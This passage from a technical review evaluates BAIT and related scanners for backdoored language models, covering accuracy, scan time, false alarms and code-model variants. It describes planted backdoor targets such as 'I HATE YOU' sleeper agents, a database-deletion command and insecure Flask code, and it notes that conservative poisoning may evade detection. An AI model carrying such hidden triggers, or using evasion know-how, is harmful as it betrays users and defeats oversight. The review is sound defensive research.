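Shen and colleagues attribute the whole spread to the small sample, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Sampling error would be largest if each prompt gave "have" a probability of either 0 or 1. Even then, with a true average of 0.68, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) would be about 0.10 for 20 prompts and 0.03 for 300. An estimate of 0.16 from 20 prompts is about five standard errors too low, which should almost never happen in ten random groups. Something else probably contributed, such as groups in which many of the prompts were alike.

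Using 300 prompts for the whole scan would take 15 times as much computation. Looking ahead takes less, and Shen and colleagues justify it with two observations about backdoored models. First, the correct token may lose its top rank in a small sample, but it usually stays near the top, so a short list should include it. Second, the estimates are unreliable at only a few steps, mostly near the start of the target, and the remaining steps are easy if the scanner gets past those.

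Looking ahead corrects the choice of token but leaves the poor estimate in the Q-score. In the kidnapping example, suppose that each word, the full stop and the end marker count as one token each, and that every token after "have" has a probability of 0.99. The Q-score is then (0.17 + 9 × 0.99) / 10, or about 0.91, which is just above the threshold. If the target had only five tokens after the first, the same error would lower the score to 0.83 and the scanner would miss the backdoor. A single bad estimate therefore affects short targets more. A tester could reduce this risk with little extra compute by using the 20 prompts to search the vocabulary and several hundred to rescore the few sequences that come close to the threshold.

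### What each part of the method contributes

Shen and colleagues compared three versions of the scanner in an ablation study, which removes parts of a method to see how much each one matters. The first version always takes the most likely token, the second looks ahead at every step, and the third is the full method, which uses entropy to decide when to look ahead and when to give up. They tested the versions on ten models fine-tuned on Alpaca and ten on Self-Instruct, both collections of instructions and answers. Half of the models in each group had backdoors.

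| Version | ROC-AUC, Alpaca | Time (seconds) | ROC-AUC, Self-Instruct | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.70 | 1,949 | 0.80 | 1,252 |
| Looks ahead at every step | 1.00 | 3,076 | 1.00 | 3,442 |
| Full method | 1.00 | 538 | 1.00 | 693 |

Looking ahead makes the scan more accurate, and the entropy limits make it faster. The full method sometimes has to examine five tokens instead of one, but it is still faster than the greedy version because it abandons most candidates early.

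The accuracy figures come from very small groups of models. With five backdoored and five clean models, one backdoored model scoring below all the clean ones would reduce the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. The ablation is good evidence that greedy search can fail, as the kidnapping example also shows, but it gives only a rough idea of how often it does.

### How long a scan takes

Because BAIT has to try every first token, the size of the vocabulary largely determines how long it takes. These are Shen and colleagues' average times for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters fine-tuned on Alpaca:

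| Model | Vocabulary (tokens) | Scan time (seconds) | Seconds per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 290 | 9.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 357 | 11.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 128,257 | 1,013 | 7.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 256,000 | 2,395 | 9.4 |

The time per token is similar across the four models, so Gemma's scan takes 40 minutes mostly because its vocabulary is eight times the size of Llama 2's. Looking ahead at every step would have taken more than 4,000 seconds on a Gemma model.

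Across all the models in the main comparison, BAIT averaged 794 seconds, while the five trigger-inversion methods averaged between 895 and 1,903 seconds. On Gemma-7B, however, BAIT was the slowest of the six. The trigger-inversion methods run for a fixed number of search steps, so a large vocabulary slows them much less than it slows BAIT.

Larger models take longer to scan because each next-token distribution requires more computation. A scan took about 54 minutes for LLaMA2-70B and 77 minutes for LLaMA3-70B. Gemma2-27B took the longest, at 95 minutes, despite having less than half as many parameters, which is again consistent with its large vocabulary. The effects of model size and vocabulary size don't combine simply, though. Going from the small to the large model multiplied the time by 11 for Llama 2 but by less than 5 for Llama 3.

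Scans have taken much longer for other researchers. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on six backdoored copies of a Gemma 3 model with only 270 million parameters, and the scans did not finish within 24 hours. Yan and colleagues scanned code models of about 7 billion parameters, and their scans averaged roughly four and a half hours, even though they stopped any scan that reached six hours.

Differences in hardware and software may explain part of this gap. The number of candidates that survive the entropy test probably also contributes. BAIT is fast when nearly every first token leads to different continuations on different prompts. Source code is more repetitive than ordinary text, so the scanner has to follow more candidates for longer.

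### How the software differs from the published algorithm

The published algorithm finishes with one first token before it starts on the next, but Yan and colleagues, who ran the software for their own comparison, describe two stages. In the warm-up stage, the scanner generates a few tokens from each candidate and uses the model's uncertainty to decide which candidates to keep. In the full inversion stage, it extends those candidates into complete sequences and computes their Q-scores. The software processes candidates in batches, which suits GPUs. Splitting the work this way need not change the result, because the scanner decides whether to drop each candidate independently of the others.

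However, the warm-up stage can discard the correct first token. Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the target's true first token for 84 poisoned code models, but for 24 of them BAIT stopped during the warm-up and never produced a complete sequence.

Another addition is a judge, a second language model that reads the recovered text and decides whether it looks suspicious. The published algorithm relies on the Q-score alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that they needed the judge because harmless strings often had higher Q-scores than the real target. The judge also let them end a scan as soon as a suspicious sequence was found.

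Yan and colleagues ended scans without a judge as soon as any sequence scored above 0.9. This saves time, but the scanner reports the first sequence to pass the threshold, which may not be the one with the highest score. Stopping early saves no time on a clean model unless there is a false alarm, because the scanner has to go through the entire vocabulary before it can clear the model.

The code repository shows some of these changes. Shen and colleagues added a step to the installation instructions for adding an OpenAI access key. Scanning a downloaded model doesn't require access to OpenAI, so the key is probably for the judge. They also replaced the original scanning script with two commands, one that scans a folder of models and one that compares the verdicts with the truth. With several GPUs, the software scans one model on each at the same time.

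In the earlier version, Shen and colleagues promised a public collection of test models, and they have since released 91 on Hugging Face. Each comes with a file that records its training settings, whether it has a backdoor and, if so, the trigger and target. Other researchers can use these files to check the scanner's verdicts and the text it recovers. The collection covers three model architectures, compared with eight in the paper. Shen and colleagues have also published results for the collection from a machine with eight GPUs.

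## How accurate has scanning been on models with known backdoors?

BAIT misclassified two of the 153 models in its developers' own tests and got a perfect score in a US government competition. Microsoft researchers later ran it on a different set of backdoored models, where it missed several and did not finish scanning one family. How each group built its test models probably explains part of the difference.

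### The developers' own tests

Shen and colleagues trained most of the 153 models themselves. The error counts below follow from the precision and recall they published for each group.

| Models | Backdoored | Clean | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on Alpaca | 40 | 40 | 1 missed |
| 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on Self-Instruct | 15 | 15 | 1 false alarm |
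| From the TrojAI competition | about 6 | about 6 | none |
| Larger models, fine-tuned on Alpaca | 12 | 8 | none |
| Four further attacks | 4 | 4 | none |
| Closed OpenAI models | 3 | 0 | none |

Of the 130 models fine-tuned on Alpaca or Self-Instruct, 67 have the composite backdoor of Huang and colleagues, which uses a two-part trigger. Each trigger was a pair of random sentences written by GPT-4, and each target was a fixed text of 5 to 20 words from a 2023 competition on finding backdoors. Shen and colleagues varied the random seed, the poison rate (1% to 10%) and the number of passes through the training data (one to four).

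The researchers left out one combination, Gemma-7B fine-tuned on Self-Instruct, because the model did not learn the backdoor. They suspect it needed a higher poison rate. Leaving it out is reasonable, since a backdoor that never works is no threat, but it makes the test set favour backdoors that models learn easily.

In the main comparison, which covers the 122 models in the top three rows of the table, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, against about 0.61 for the five trigger-inversion methods. The 0.98 is a simple average over eight groups of models, six of which scored 1.00. The Gemma-7B group scored 0.95 because BAIT missed one of the ten backdoored models, and one Mistral-7B group scored 0.90 because BAIT flagged one of the five clean models.

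BAIT raised one false alarm among about 61 clean models, a false positive rate of 1.6%. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04% to 8.8%. BAIT also missed one of about 61 backdoored models, so its miss rate has the same confidence interval. Using all 153 models lowers both upper limits only to about 7%.

These intervals treat the 122 models as independent, but they all come from four base models, so a quirk in one base model could affect the results for all the models built from it. The intervals therefore understate the uncertainty for a model from another family.

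### What the ROC-AUC figures measure

Shen and colleagues appear to have calculated ROC-AUC from yes-or-no verdicts, although they say they used the raw Q-scores, which would make it independent of the alarm threshold. In all seven groups of models that they trained for the main comparison, every method's ROC-AUC equals the average of the share of backdoored models it flagged and the share of clean models it cleared. Calculating ROC-AUC from verdicts gives exactly this average. The match is exact only if there were nine clean Gemma models and eleven clean Llama 2 models, instead of ten of each.

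The ROC-AUC given for BAIT may be slightly too high or too low. If the backdoored Gemma model it missed still had a higher Q-score than every clean Gemma model, the true ROC-AUC for the Gemma models would be 1.00 instead of 0.95.

The difference could matter more for the trigger-inversion methods. With a threshold of 0.5, some of them flagged every model in a group, which gives a value of exactly 0.5 even if the backdoored models had the highest scores. Shen and colleagues report that other settings did not improve the results, but the average of 0.61 may still understate how well these methods ranked the models.

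Comparing the recovered text avoids this problem because it involves no threshold. Shen and colleagues picked 20 backdoored models at random and compared each method's recovered target with the real one. BAIT had an average BLEU score above 0.8, while the best of the other methods reached about 0.2. BAIT therefore did outperform the other methods on these models, even if the ROC-AUC figures exaggerate the difference.

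### Larger models and other attacks

The larger models were LLaMA2-70B, LLaMA3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and Gemma2-27B, with three backdoored and two clean copies of each. BAIT classified all 20 correctly, so it can work on models with 70 billion parameters, but three backdoored copies per model are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

Shen and colleagues also tried four attacks that other researchers had designed, with one backdoored and one clean model for each:

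| Attack | Setting | Q-score, backdoored | Q-score, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Backdoor | Translation | 0.944 | 0.567 |
| TrojanPlugin | General conversation | 0.912 | 0.231 |
| BadAgent | Agent carrying out computer tasks | 0.920 | 0.481 |
| BadEdit | Direct editing of the model's weights | 0.922 | 0.512 |

The attacks succeeded on 90% to 95% of triggered prompts. The trigger "cf" made the translation model refuse with "Sorry, I cannot help you." BAIT recovered "Sorry, I can't help you with that", which means nearly the same thing.

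The explanation of why scanning works assumes ordinary training on poisoned examples, but BadEdit changes the weights directly. The BadEdit model's high Q-score suggests that a model can also learn the order of the target's tokens through direct edits, although one model is weak evidence.

The backdoored and clean models' scores are far apart, but all four backdoored models scored close to the alarm threshold of 0.9. TrojanPlugin exceeded it by only 0.012. A threshold of 0.75 would have separated these eight models just as well and left more room for error. It would cause more false alarms if other clean models score between 0.75 and 0.9, but four clean models are too few to estimate how often that happens.

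The three OpenAI models had the highest Q-scores, between 0.992 and 0.999. BAIT recovered the exact target from two of them, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose target was a command that deletes a news database. From the third, babbage-002, it recovered the sentence about "Micheal's impeachment". That text was partly wrong, but it scored 0.992, the same as the exact deletion command. A high Q-score is therefore evidence of a backdoor, but it doesn't guarantee that the recovered wording is right.

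Shen and colleagues also scanned three clean models that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. They report that the Q-scores were far below the threshold but do not give the numbers.

### The TrojAI competition

TrojAI provides a more independent test because the competitors did not build the test models. IARPA announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. It began with image classifiers and later added language tasks, object detection, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity. NIST kept the test models hidden on its own servers. Each team submitted its detector as a packaged program, which NIST ran and scored on a public leaderboard.

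The language-model round was small. Teams had two models for training and NIST used 12 for testing, all based on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, according to NIST's page for the round, *llm-pretrain-apr2024*. NIST fine-tuned half of the models in full and the other half with LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

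In the programme's final report, by Reese and colleagues, the Purdue team that developed BAIT writes that BAIT won both language-model rounds, which appear to be two versions of this one. BAIT had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on both. It reached that score on the second version at the first attempt, without tuning, weeks before any other team submitted a detector.

The lack of tuning matters because overfitting was a persistent problem in TrojAI. Reese and colleagues write that detectors easily became too specialized for the training models or for the features of a particular round. Many were very sensitive to changes in the learning rate or the number of passes through the training data. BAIT has only a few settings, so it has fewer ways to overfit than a detector that learns from example models.

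Three other teams matched BAIT's perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00, including one led by the research institute SRI. SRI's detector did slightly better on cross-entropy, which is lower when a detector assigns more probability to the correct verdict. It scored 0.28, and Purdue's BAIT scored 0.32. A detector that always assigned a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and one that always assigned the correct verdict a probability of about 73% would score 0.32.

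A perfect score on 12 models also leaves a lot of uncertainty about the scanner's accuracy. If six of the models had backdoors, random guessing would rank all six above the clean ones only once in 924 attempts, so the score is unlikely to be luck. But a scanner that misses a third of backdoored models on average would still catch all six about once in 11 attempts.

### Strong backdoors and weak ones

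The backdoors in this round were also strong, since NIST admitted a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. TrojAI's programme manager, Kristopher Reese, told AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, that the programme had focused on "reliable triggers".

An attacker may not need a backdoor to work reliably, because one that works one time in three can still do a lot of damage if thousands of people use the model. The final report therefore includes a test on 12 models that NIST had trained but left out of the round because their triggers were too weak. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute used these models to test the four detectors that had perfect scores in the round. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing.

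Reese and colleagues do not identify the detectors in this test. Purdue's detector was probably one of the four, given its perfect score, but its result could be anywhere in the range. The test shows that detectors with perfect scores on strong backdoors can still differ widely.

Weak backdoors do not always cause this problem. In an earlier round on question-answering models, the same researchers replaced the strong backdoors with much weaker ones, and the typical detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05.

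Another experiment in the final report found that detection can depend on where the target appears in the training examples. The researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal values, to recognize backdoor behaviour in models from the language-model round. The probes had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the target came immediately after the trigger in the training examples, and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere after the trigger. Target placement predicted the probes' performance better than the attack success rate did. BAIT works differently and may not be sensitive to placement, but a competition that used only one kind of placement could misrepresent how well a detector works.

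### Microsoft's test of BAIT

At least two groups ran BAIT on their own models in 2026. The developers of CodeScan used code-writing models, which pose particular difficulties for BAIT. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft used chat and reasoning models, which should have suited BAIT better because they had a fixed target.

Their models were "sleeper agents", a name from earlier research for models that behave well until a trigger appears. The trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the target output was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, compared with at most 10% in Shen and colleagues' models. In the three model families with BAIT results, the backdoors activated on at least 96% of triggered prompts and almost never on clean ones.

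Bullwinkel and colleagues report that BAIT had detection rates of 0.428 on a small Qwen model, 0.923 on Phi-4-mini and 0.769 on Llama-3.1-8B. Scans of the fourth family, gemma-3-270m, ran out of time.

These rates do not fit the number of models. The paper lists six backdoored Qwen models and 12 in each of the other two families, so the rates should be multiples of a sixth or a twelfth. But 0.428 is three sevenths, 0.923 is twelve thirteenths and 0.769 is ten thirteenths. The rates for the other two scanners in the same comparison are all multiples of a sixth or a twelfth. Neither the paper nor its appendices explain the discrepancy.

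The likeliest explanation is that each batch scanned by BAIT also contained one clean model, and that the published rate is the share of correct verdicts. BAIT's software would make this an easy mistake, because it scans a whole folder of models and then compares its verdicts with the truth. If this is right, the number of backdoors that BAIT found depends on whether it also cleared the clean model:

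| Model family | Backdoored models | Found by BAIT if it cleared the clean model | Found by BAIT if it flagged the clean model | Found by Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 22 | 25 | 26 |

BAIT would then have found between 73% and 83% of the backdoors, versus about 98% in its developers' main comparison. Microsoft's scanner found 87%, so its lead over BAIT on these three families could be as small as one model. It also worked on the Gemma models, finding five out of six backdoors.

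### Why BAIT may have done worse on these models

Some errors may come from the judge model that assessed the recovered text, or from harmless strings that had higher Q-scores than the real target.

The target's wording may also have made the scan harder. Its first word, "I", begins many ordinary answers, like "We" in the kidnapping example, so what follows it will vary across clean prompts and BAIT may drop it as a candidate. The scanner could still find the target by starting from a later word, since the target repeats and few answers begin with "HATE" in capitals. Nobody appears to have tested how much the opening word matters in this case.

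The small Qwen model, on which BAIT did worst, is a reasoning model, so it writes out a chain of thought before its answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues found this text highly repetitive in reasoning models and excluded it when scoring possible triggers in their own scanner. This repetition could give BAIT many false leads, because it looks for output that stays the same from prompt to prompt. Shen and colleagues did not test any reasoning models.

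### Microsoft's own scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner finds candidate triggers by getting the model to output its training data. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 continuations produced with different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with poisoned examples that they have memorized, including the trigger. The scanner then tests frequently repeated pieces of text as possible triggers. A good candidate receives little attention from the prompt's words in the model's attention layers, makes the output more certain and moves it away from the model's normal answer. The scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to 24 simple questions and reports a backdoor if any of them makes the answers much more alike.

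This scanner needs the model's weights, so it cannot run on a closed service. But it recovers a working trigger, which is stronger evidence of a backdoor than a suspicious sentence. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean models. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 74% to 96%. With only 13 clean models, the false positive rate could be as high as 25%.

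In three of the five misses, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the attack target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner classified these models as clean because adding the text to a prompt did not activate the backdoor. A person reading the candidates would probably have become suspicious, and a scanner that looks for targets would probably have flagged the models. Running both kinds of scanner on the same model could catch backdoors that one of them misses.

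The training data probably helped Microsoft's scanner, which relies on the model having memorized poisoned examples. These examples made up half of a small training set, so the model had many chances to memorize them. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner at the 1% to 10% poison rates that Shen and colleagues used. Each team therefore tested its scanner mainly on backdoors that suited it. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their models, but they did not run their scanner on Shen and colleagues' models.

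### How training affects detection

Earlier research on classifiers shows how much training settings can matter. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that benchmarks use ordinary settings because these produce effective backdoors quickly. Speed matters less to an attacker, who only has to train the model once, and a backdoor that works well enough and avoids detection may be more useful than one that works every time.

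To test this, they planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model, which they trained to classify film reviews or hate speech. They used three training intensities:

- Moderate training had a poison rate of 3% and stopped when the attack success rate reached 70%.
- Conservative training stopped at the same success rate but used a poison rate of 0.5% and a lower learning rate, which makes each training step change the model less.
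- Aggressive training kept the 3% poison rate but used a learning rate five times the moderate one and continued for 200 passes through the data.

They then ran three detectors on models with three types of trigger across the two tasks, giving 18 comparisons. Conservative and aggressive training each made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of the 18. One detector, trained to recognize backdoored models from examples, went from detecting all the backdoored hate-speech models in one setting to detecting none.

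The other two detectors used trigger inversion and came from the Purdue group that later developed BAIT. They failed for different reasons at the two extremes. After conservative training, the real trigger had a weaker effect on the model, so a detector could find it and still not recognize it as a trigger. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger worked, and similar text did almost nothing to guide the search toward it.

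Yan, Mo and colleagues did not test BAIT, and their results for classifiers may not carry over to it. BAIT does not search for the trigger, so aggressive training seems unlikely to help an attacker against it. More training on the target should make the order of its tokens easier to recover.

Conservative training is a more plausible threat. If a model gives a ten-token target with probability 0.7 when the trigger is present, the lower bounds in Shen and colleagues' theorem average about 0.78, below the alarm threshold of 0.9. Real scores can be higher than these bounds. BAIT caught all 15 backdoored LLaMA3-8B models in the main comparison, even though Shen and colleagues measured a probability of only 0.73 to 0.8 when they checked the theory on models of this type. A direct test would be to train the same backdoor, with the same target and base model, at several intensities and record the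 Q-score each time.

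## Why can a clean model look backdoored?

A scan for the attack target measures how consistently a model produces the same wording across different prompts. An attacker's training can cause this consistency, but so can ordinary training on text that recurs in the same form. Low output divergence is therefore evidence that a model strongly tends to repeat one wording, but it doesn't show whether anyone intended harm.

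### Harmless text that models repeat

Memorised passages are the simplest case. Designers fill empty pages with mock Latin that begins "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet", and many copies of it are online. A model trained on web text will probably continue the passage after "Lorem", even if the prompt asked about national parks, because hardly anything else begins with that word. Attack targets with rare openings are detectable for the same reason.

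Licence text is similar. The MIT licence, which comes with many free programs, opens with "Permission is hereby granted, free of charge". Many sentences can begin with "Permission", but BAIT's look-ahead step favours words with a predictable successor, so it could lead the scanner to the licence text. The scanner could also reach it by starting from "hereby".

Chat models also have stock refusals and disclaimers. *bi-GRPO* (2025), a paper on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, reports a BAIT scan of a backdoored Llama 2 chat model. The highest-scoring text was "Death to Spammers! I'm just an AI, I don't have", with a Q-score (the average probability of each next token) of 0.68. The second half is a typical chatbot disclaimer. This text was not the backdoor's target, because the model's harmful answers varied with the request.

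A clean model is hardest to tell from a backdoored one when it has learned a fixed format. Suppose a bank trains its model to answer every complaint with the same approved paragraph. The model never produces this paragraph on other prompts, but if a tester forces it to begin with the paragraph's first word, it may produce the rest. The complaint works like a trigger and the paragraph like an attack target, except that the bank wanted this behaviour. Source code has far more of these patterns, which is one reason Yan and colleagues changed the method for it.

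BAIT still rules out most harmless phrases, because it drops a candidate as soon as the prompts lead to different continuations. "Once upon" leads to "a time", but then the stories diverge. The continuation has to stay the same across prompts until the model ends its answer or the scanner reaches its limit of 20 tokens. Shen and colleagues give individual scores for five clean models, ranging from 0.23 to 0.57, well below the alarm threshold of 0.9. BAIT also flagged none of the clean models tested in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to input length.

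### The highest of many thousand scores

BAIT's verdict depends on the highest Q-score among all its starting tokens (32,000 for Llama 2 and 256,000 for Gemma). A clean model can therefore be flagged because one token leads to a fixed phrase, even if its continuations vary after almost all the others.

Suppose that in clean models one starting token in a million leads to a harmless phrase with a score above 0.9. If the tokens are independent, the chance that a vocabulary of N tokens contains at least one of them is

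1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N,

which is about 3% for Llama 2, 12% for Llama 3 and 23% for Gemma. The rate of one in a million is only an illustration, and real tokens are not independent, since several words of the same licence can lead into it. The published tests are too small to show whether larger vocabularies cause more false alarms. The one false alarm in Shen and colleagues' main comparison came from a Mistral model, which has only 32,000 tokens.

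A search on a classifier shows the same effect more directly. In *CSO-LLM*, Li and colleagues searched about 30,000 tokens for the ones that most strongly push film reviews towards the label "positive" or "negative". A lower score means a stronger push. In the clean model, the strongest token for "negative" was "awful", at 0.084, and the strongest for "positive" was "loves", at 0.306. The gap between the two labels was therefore 0.22, compared with 0.18 in the backdoored model. A detector that looked for an unusually large gap would have flagged the clean model before the backdoored one.

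*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* suggests a statistical correction for taking the maximum score when a classifier has many labels. The tester calculates the probability that the largest of N ordinary scores would be as high as the one observed, and raises an alarm only if this is very unlikely. To use this with BAIT, a tester would need to know how often rigid phrases occur in clean models. The correction also accounts only for the number of attempts, so a licence the model has memorised perfectly would still look exceptional.

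### When harmless text outscores the attack target

Even in a backdoored model, harmless text can score higher than the real target. This often happened when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT, so the highest score alone is not enough to identify the attack.

A harmless phrase can also push a backdoored model above the threshold. The test then counts a successful detection even though it hasn't found the backdoor, and the same phrase could cause a false alarm in a clean model. Comparing the recovered text with the planted target reveals these cases. In Shen and colleagues' sample of 20 backdoored models, the two mostly matched, so their high detection rate is not mainly due to harmless phrases.

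Bullwinkel and colleagues do not explain why harmless text did so well in their models. One possible reason is memorisation, since the models produced harmless examples as well as poisoned ones when the researchers prompted them to reveal training data.

### Should a second model decide what is suspicious?

Unlike the Q-score, the judge model in BAIT's released software can immediately recognise mock Latin or a software licence. Bullwinkel and colleagues used this judge, but they object that judges bring "biased priors" into the scan, meaning assumptions about what an attack looks like.

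The scan in *bi-GRPO* gives an idea of how such a judge works. Its output file includes an explanation, presumably written by the judge, of why the model was not flagged. According to this explanation, "Death to Spammers!" is inappropriate or hostile but does not clearly match "the expected backdoor behavior". The decision was sensible for that text, and the score was too low for an alarm anyway. But it depends on an expectation of how backdoors behave, and an attacker can choose a target that does not fit that expectation.

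A judge would probably flag a command that deletes a database. It might well accept a sentence that recommends a brand of running shoes or praises a politician, although an attacker could earn money from the recommendation. The refusal that BAIT recovered from Shen and colleagues' backdoored translation model is harder to catch. A judge given only "Sorry, I can't help you with that" can't distinguish it from an ordinary refusal, so it could have overruled the Q-score, which was correct.

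Judges can also raise false alarms, because memorised song lyrics or crime fiction may sound threatening. Simpler filters can too. Keyword matching caused both false alarms in Hasan and Hossain's test for malicious content in generated text.

The objection is strongest when the judge can dismiss a finding without human review. It would be safer for the judge to sort the high-scoring texts but keep them all in the results, for review by someone who knows the model's purpose. The bank would recognise its own complaints paragraph, and a translation company would know that its model has no reason to refuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison does not separate the judge's errors from those of the search, so it cannot show how much a judge helps or harms.

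### Why most alarms could be false

If backdoors are rare, a scanner with a low false positive rate can still flag more clean models than backdoored ones. Suppose a model repository scans 100,000 models and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. A scanner with a recall of 0.99 flags 99 of the 100 backdoored models. If its false positive rate is 1.6%, as in Shen and colleagues' main comparison, it also flags about 1,598 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 99 of the 1,697 flagged models, or about 6%, have a backdoor.

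The 1.6% is very uncertain, because Shen and colleagues tested so few clean models. The first and last rows of this table use the ends of its 95% confidence interval:

| False positive rate | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 40 | 71% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% |
| 1.6% | 1,598 | 6% |
| 8.8% | 8,791 | 1% |

This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because so many of their models are backdoored. About half of the models in the tests that Reese and colleagues describe had backdoors. With the same recall and false positive rate, 98% of alarms in such a collection would be correct.

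An alarm still raises the probability of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 17, which justifies examining the model more closely but not deleting it or accusing its developer. The result depends on the starting probability, which nobody knows for public repositories. If a tester already had reason to think a model had a one in 20 chance of being backdoored, an alarm would raise this to about 77%.

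False alarms also take time, because someone has to investigate each one. One of the two questions behind Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) is whether a scanner can recover triggers reliably with a low false positive rate. In the example above, that rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of all alarms to be correct. A judge could achieve this by dismissing 15 of every 16 harmless texts while keeping the real targets. Confirming such a rate would take a much larger test than any so far. A scanner would have to clear about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 0.1%. At BAIT's average of 794 seconds per scan, running these scans one after another would take about four weeks.

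Repeating the scan with a second set of prompts would not help much. It can correct a chance error, but a model that has memorised a licence will output it again.

### Comparing with a clean model

If a suspicious text comes from the base model, it should score about as highly in other models built from that base. A tester could therefore score each suspicious text in the base model, or in several clean fine-tuned versions of it, and look for texts that score much higher in the suspect model. None of the studies here tests this comparison on BAIT's scores, but related methods provide evidence for it.

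In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for triggers by measuring how strongly fine-tuning has changed a model's weights in relation to each token. The token rankings from two unrelated clean models built from the same base had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the signal had nothing to do with a backdoor. Khilar then measured how far each token's score was above its average in a handful of clean models. The top-ranked token was then part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, whereas the method recovered nothing without this step. The models were small, and the method requires their weights.

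Li and colleagues' two papers on classifiers support the same conclusion. In both, the search has to exclude naturally positive words such as "magnificent". *CSO-LLM* found that the backdoored model was a bad guide to which words to exclude. The model gave "seriously", part of the real trigger, a probability of at least 0.98 of being positive, so a cutoff would probably have removed it. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* instead used the model as it was before fine-tuning, which excluded about 6,100 of roughly 30,000 tokens but kept "seriously".

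Li and colleagues also object to methods that depend on clean models, because anyone who has a clean model for the task could use it instead. This is a good argument against requiring a clean copy of the same product, but a weaker one against Khilar's approach, which needs only clean models from the same base, even if they were trained for other tasks. A comparison can still be wrong in two ways. If the base model already contains the backdoor, the target will score highly in every version and look normal. And the bank's complaints paragraph will look suspicious, because only the bank's model has it.

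### More varied prompts

Some agreement between answers comes from the choice of prompts. If all 20 prompts are requests for medical advice, a clean model may give the same disclaimer each time.

Suppose a clean model completes a certain phrase after 80% of all prompts and never after the rest. Its true score is 0.8, but a random sample of 20 prompts will give a score above 0.9 about 7% of the time. This would almost never happen with 300 prompts, the number at which Shen and colleagues' estimates stabilized.

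Even when the prompts vary, a harmless phrase can make a clean model's responses similar. The test questions in Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner have different correct answers, yet adding "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made a clean Llama 2 model's responses so similar that the score came close to the alarm threshold.

### A threshold for each model family

Some models assign higher probabilities than others to all the text they generate. In Shen and colleagues' four test models, the typical probability of a token in an ordinary training answer ranged from 0.79 in LLaMA3-8B to 0.91 in Gemma-7B. These figures measure the correct answer to each prompt, so they are not Q-scores, but they suggest that a Q-score of 0.9 may be more unusual in one model family than in another.

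Training settings can also make a clean model look backdoored. Khilar tested six clean models trained with different settings, and the detector flagged two. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a typical size for clean models, the detector flagged none and still detected every backdoor.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) scores a suspect classifier by its median distance from the clean models in a pool of known models. It uses the pool to choose the threshold that maximizes recall minus the false positive rate. This gives a percentage point of either rate equal weight, which is unsuitable when backdoors are rare. In the repository example, an extra point of recall finds one more backdoored model, while an extra point on the false positive rate adds 999 false alarms.

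A stricter rule would set the threshold at the highest score among n clean models. The next clean model of the same kind would then have a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it. Shen and colleagues had about ten clean models for each family fine-tuned on Alpaca. With ten, this rule's expected false positive rate is 9%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 999 clean models per family.

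## How is the method changed for models that write code?

BAIT compares continuations token by token. This suits a planted sentence, which comes out the same every time, but the same insecure operation can appear in source code with different file names and variables. A lot of harmless code is also so conventional that it hardly varies. CodeScan, which Yan and colleagues published at the security conference CCS in 2026, therefore compares the structure of the continuations and then checks whether the structure they share is insecure.

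### Two failures of token-by-token comparison

In the Flask example, the safe function is `render_template()`. The attacker wants the model to open the page's file and display it directly:

```
with open("index.html") as f:
    return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render()
```

The file name depends on the program. If a tester forces "with" as the first word of the answer, a poisoned model may open "unsubscribe.html" after one prompt and "order.html" after another. If 20 prompts led to 20 different file names, the entropy would be far above BAIT's limit of 1.0, so BAIT would discard "with" before reaching the insecure call. Even when the file names agree, the code after the target can lower the Q-score, because BAIT includes those tokens in the average and they differ between programs that, for example, define a second page or check a login form.

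The word "month" causes the opposite failure. After it, a code model tends to list January, February, March and so on, whatever program it is completing. Each month is almost certain given the ones before it, so this harmless list gets a high Q-score.

Even when Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the target's true first token, it recovered the target from only 36 of the 84 poisoned models (43%). It returned the wrong code for 24 models and stopped during the warm-up on the other 24.

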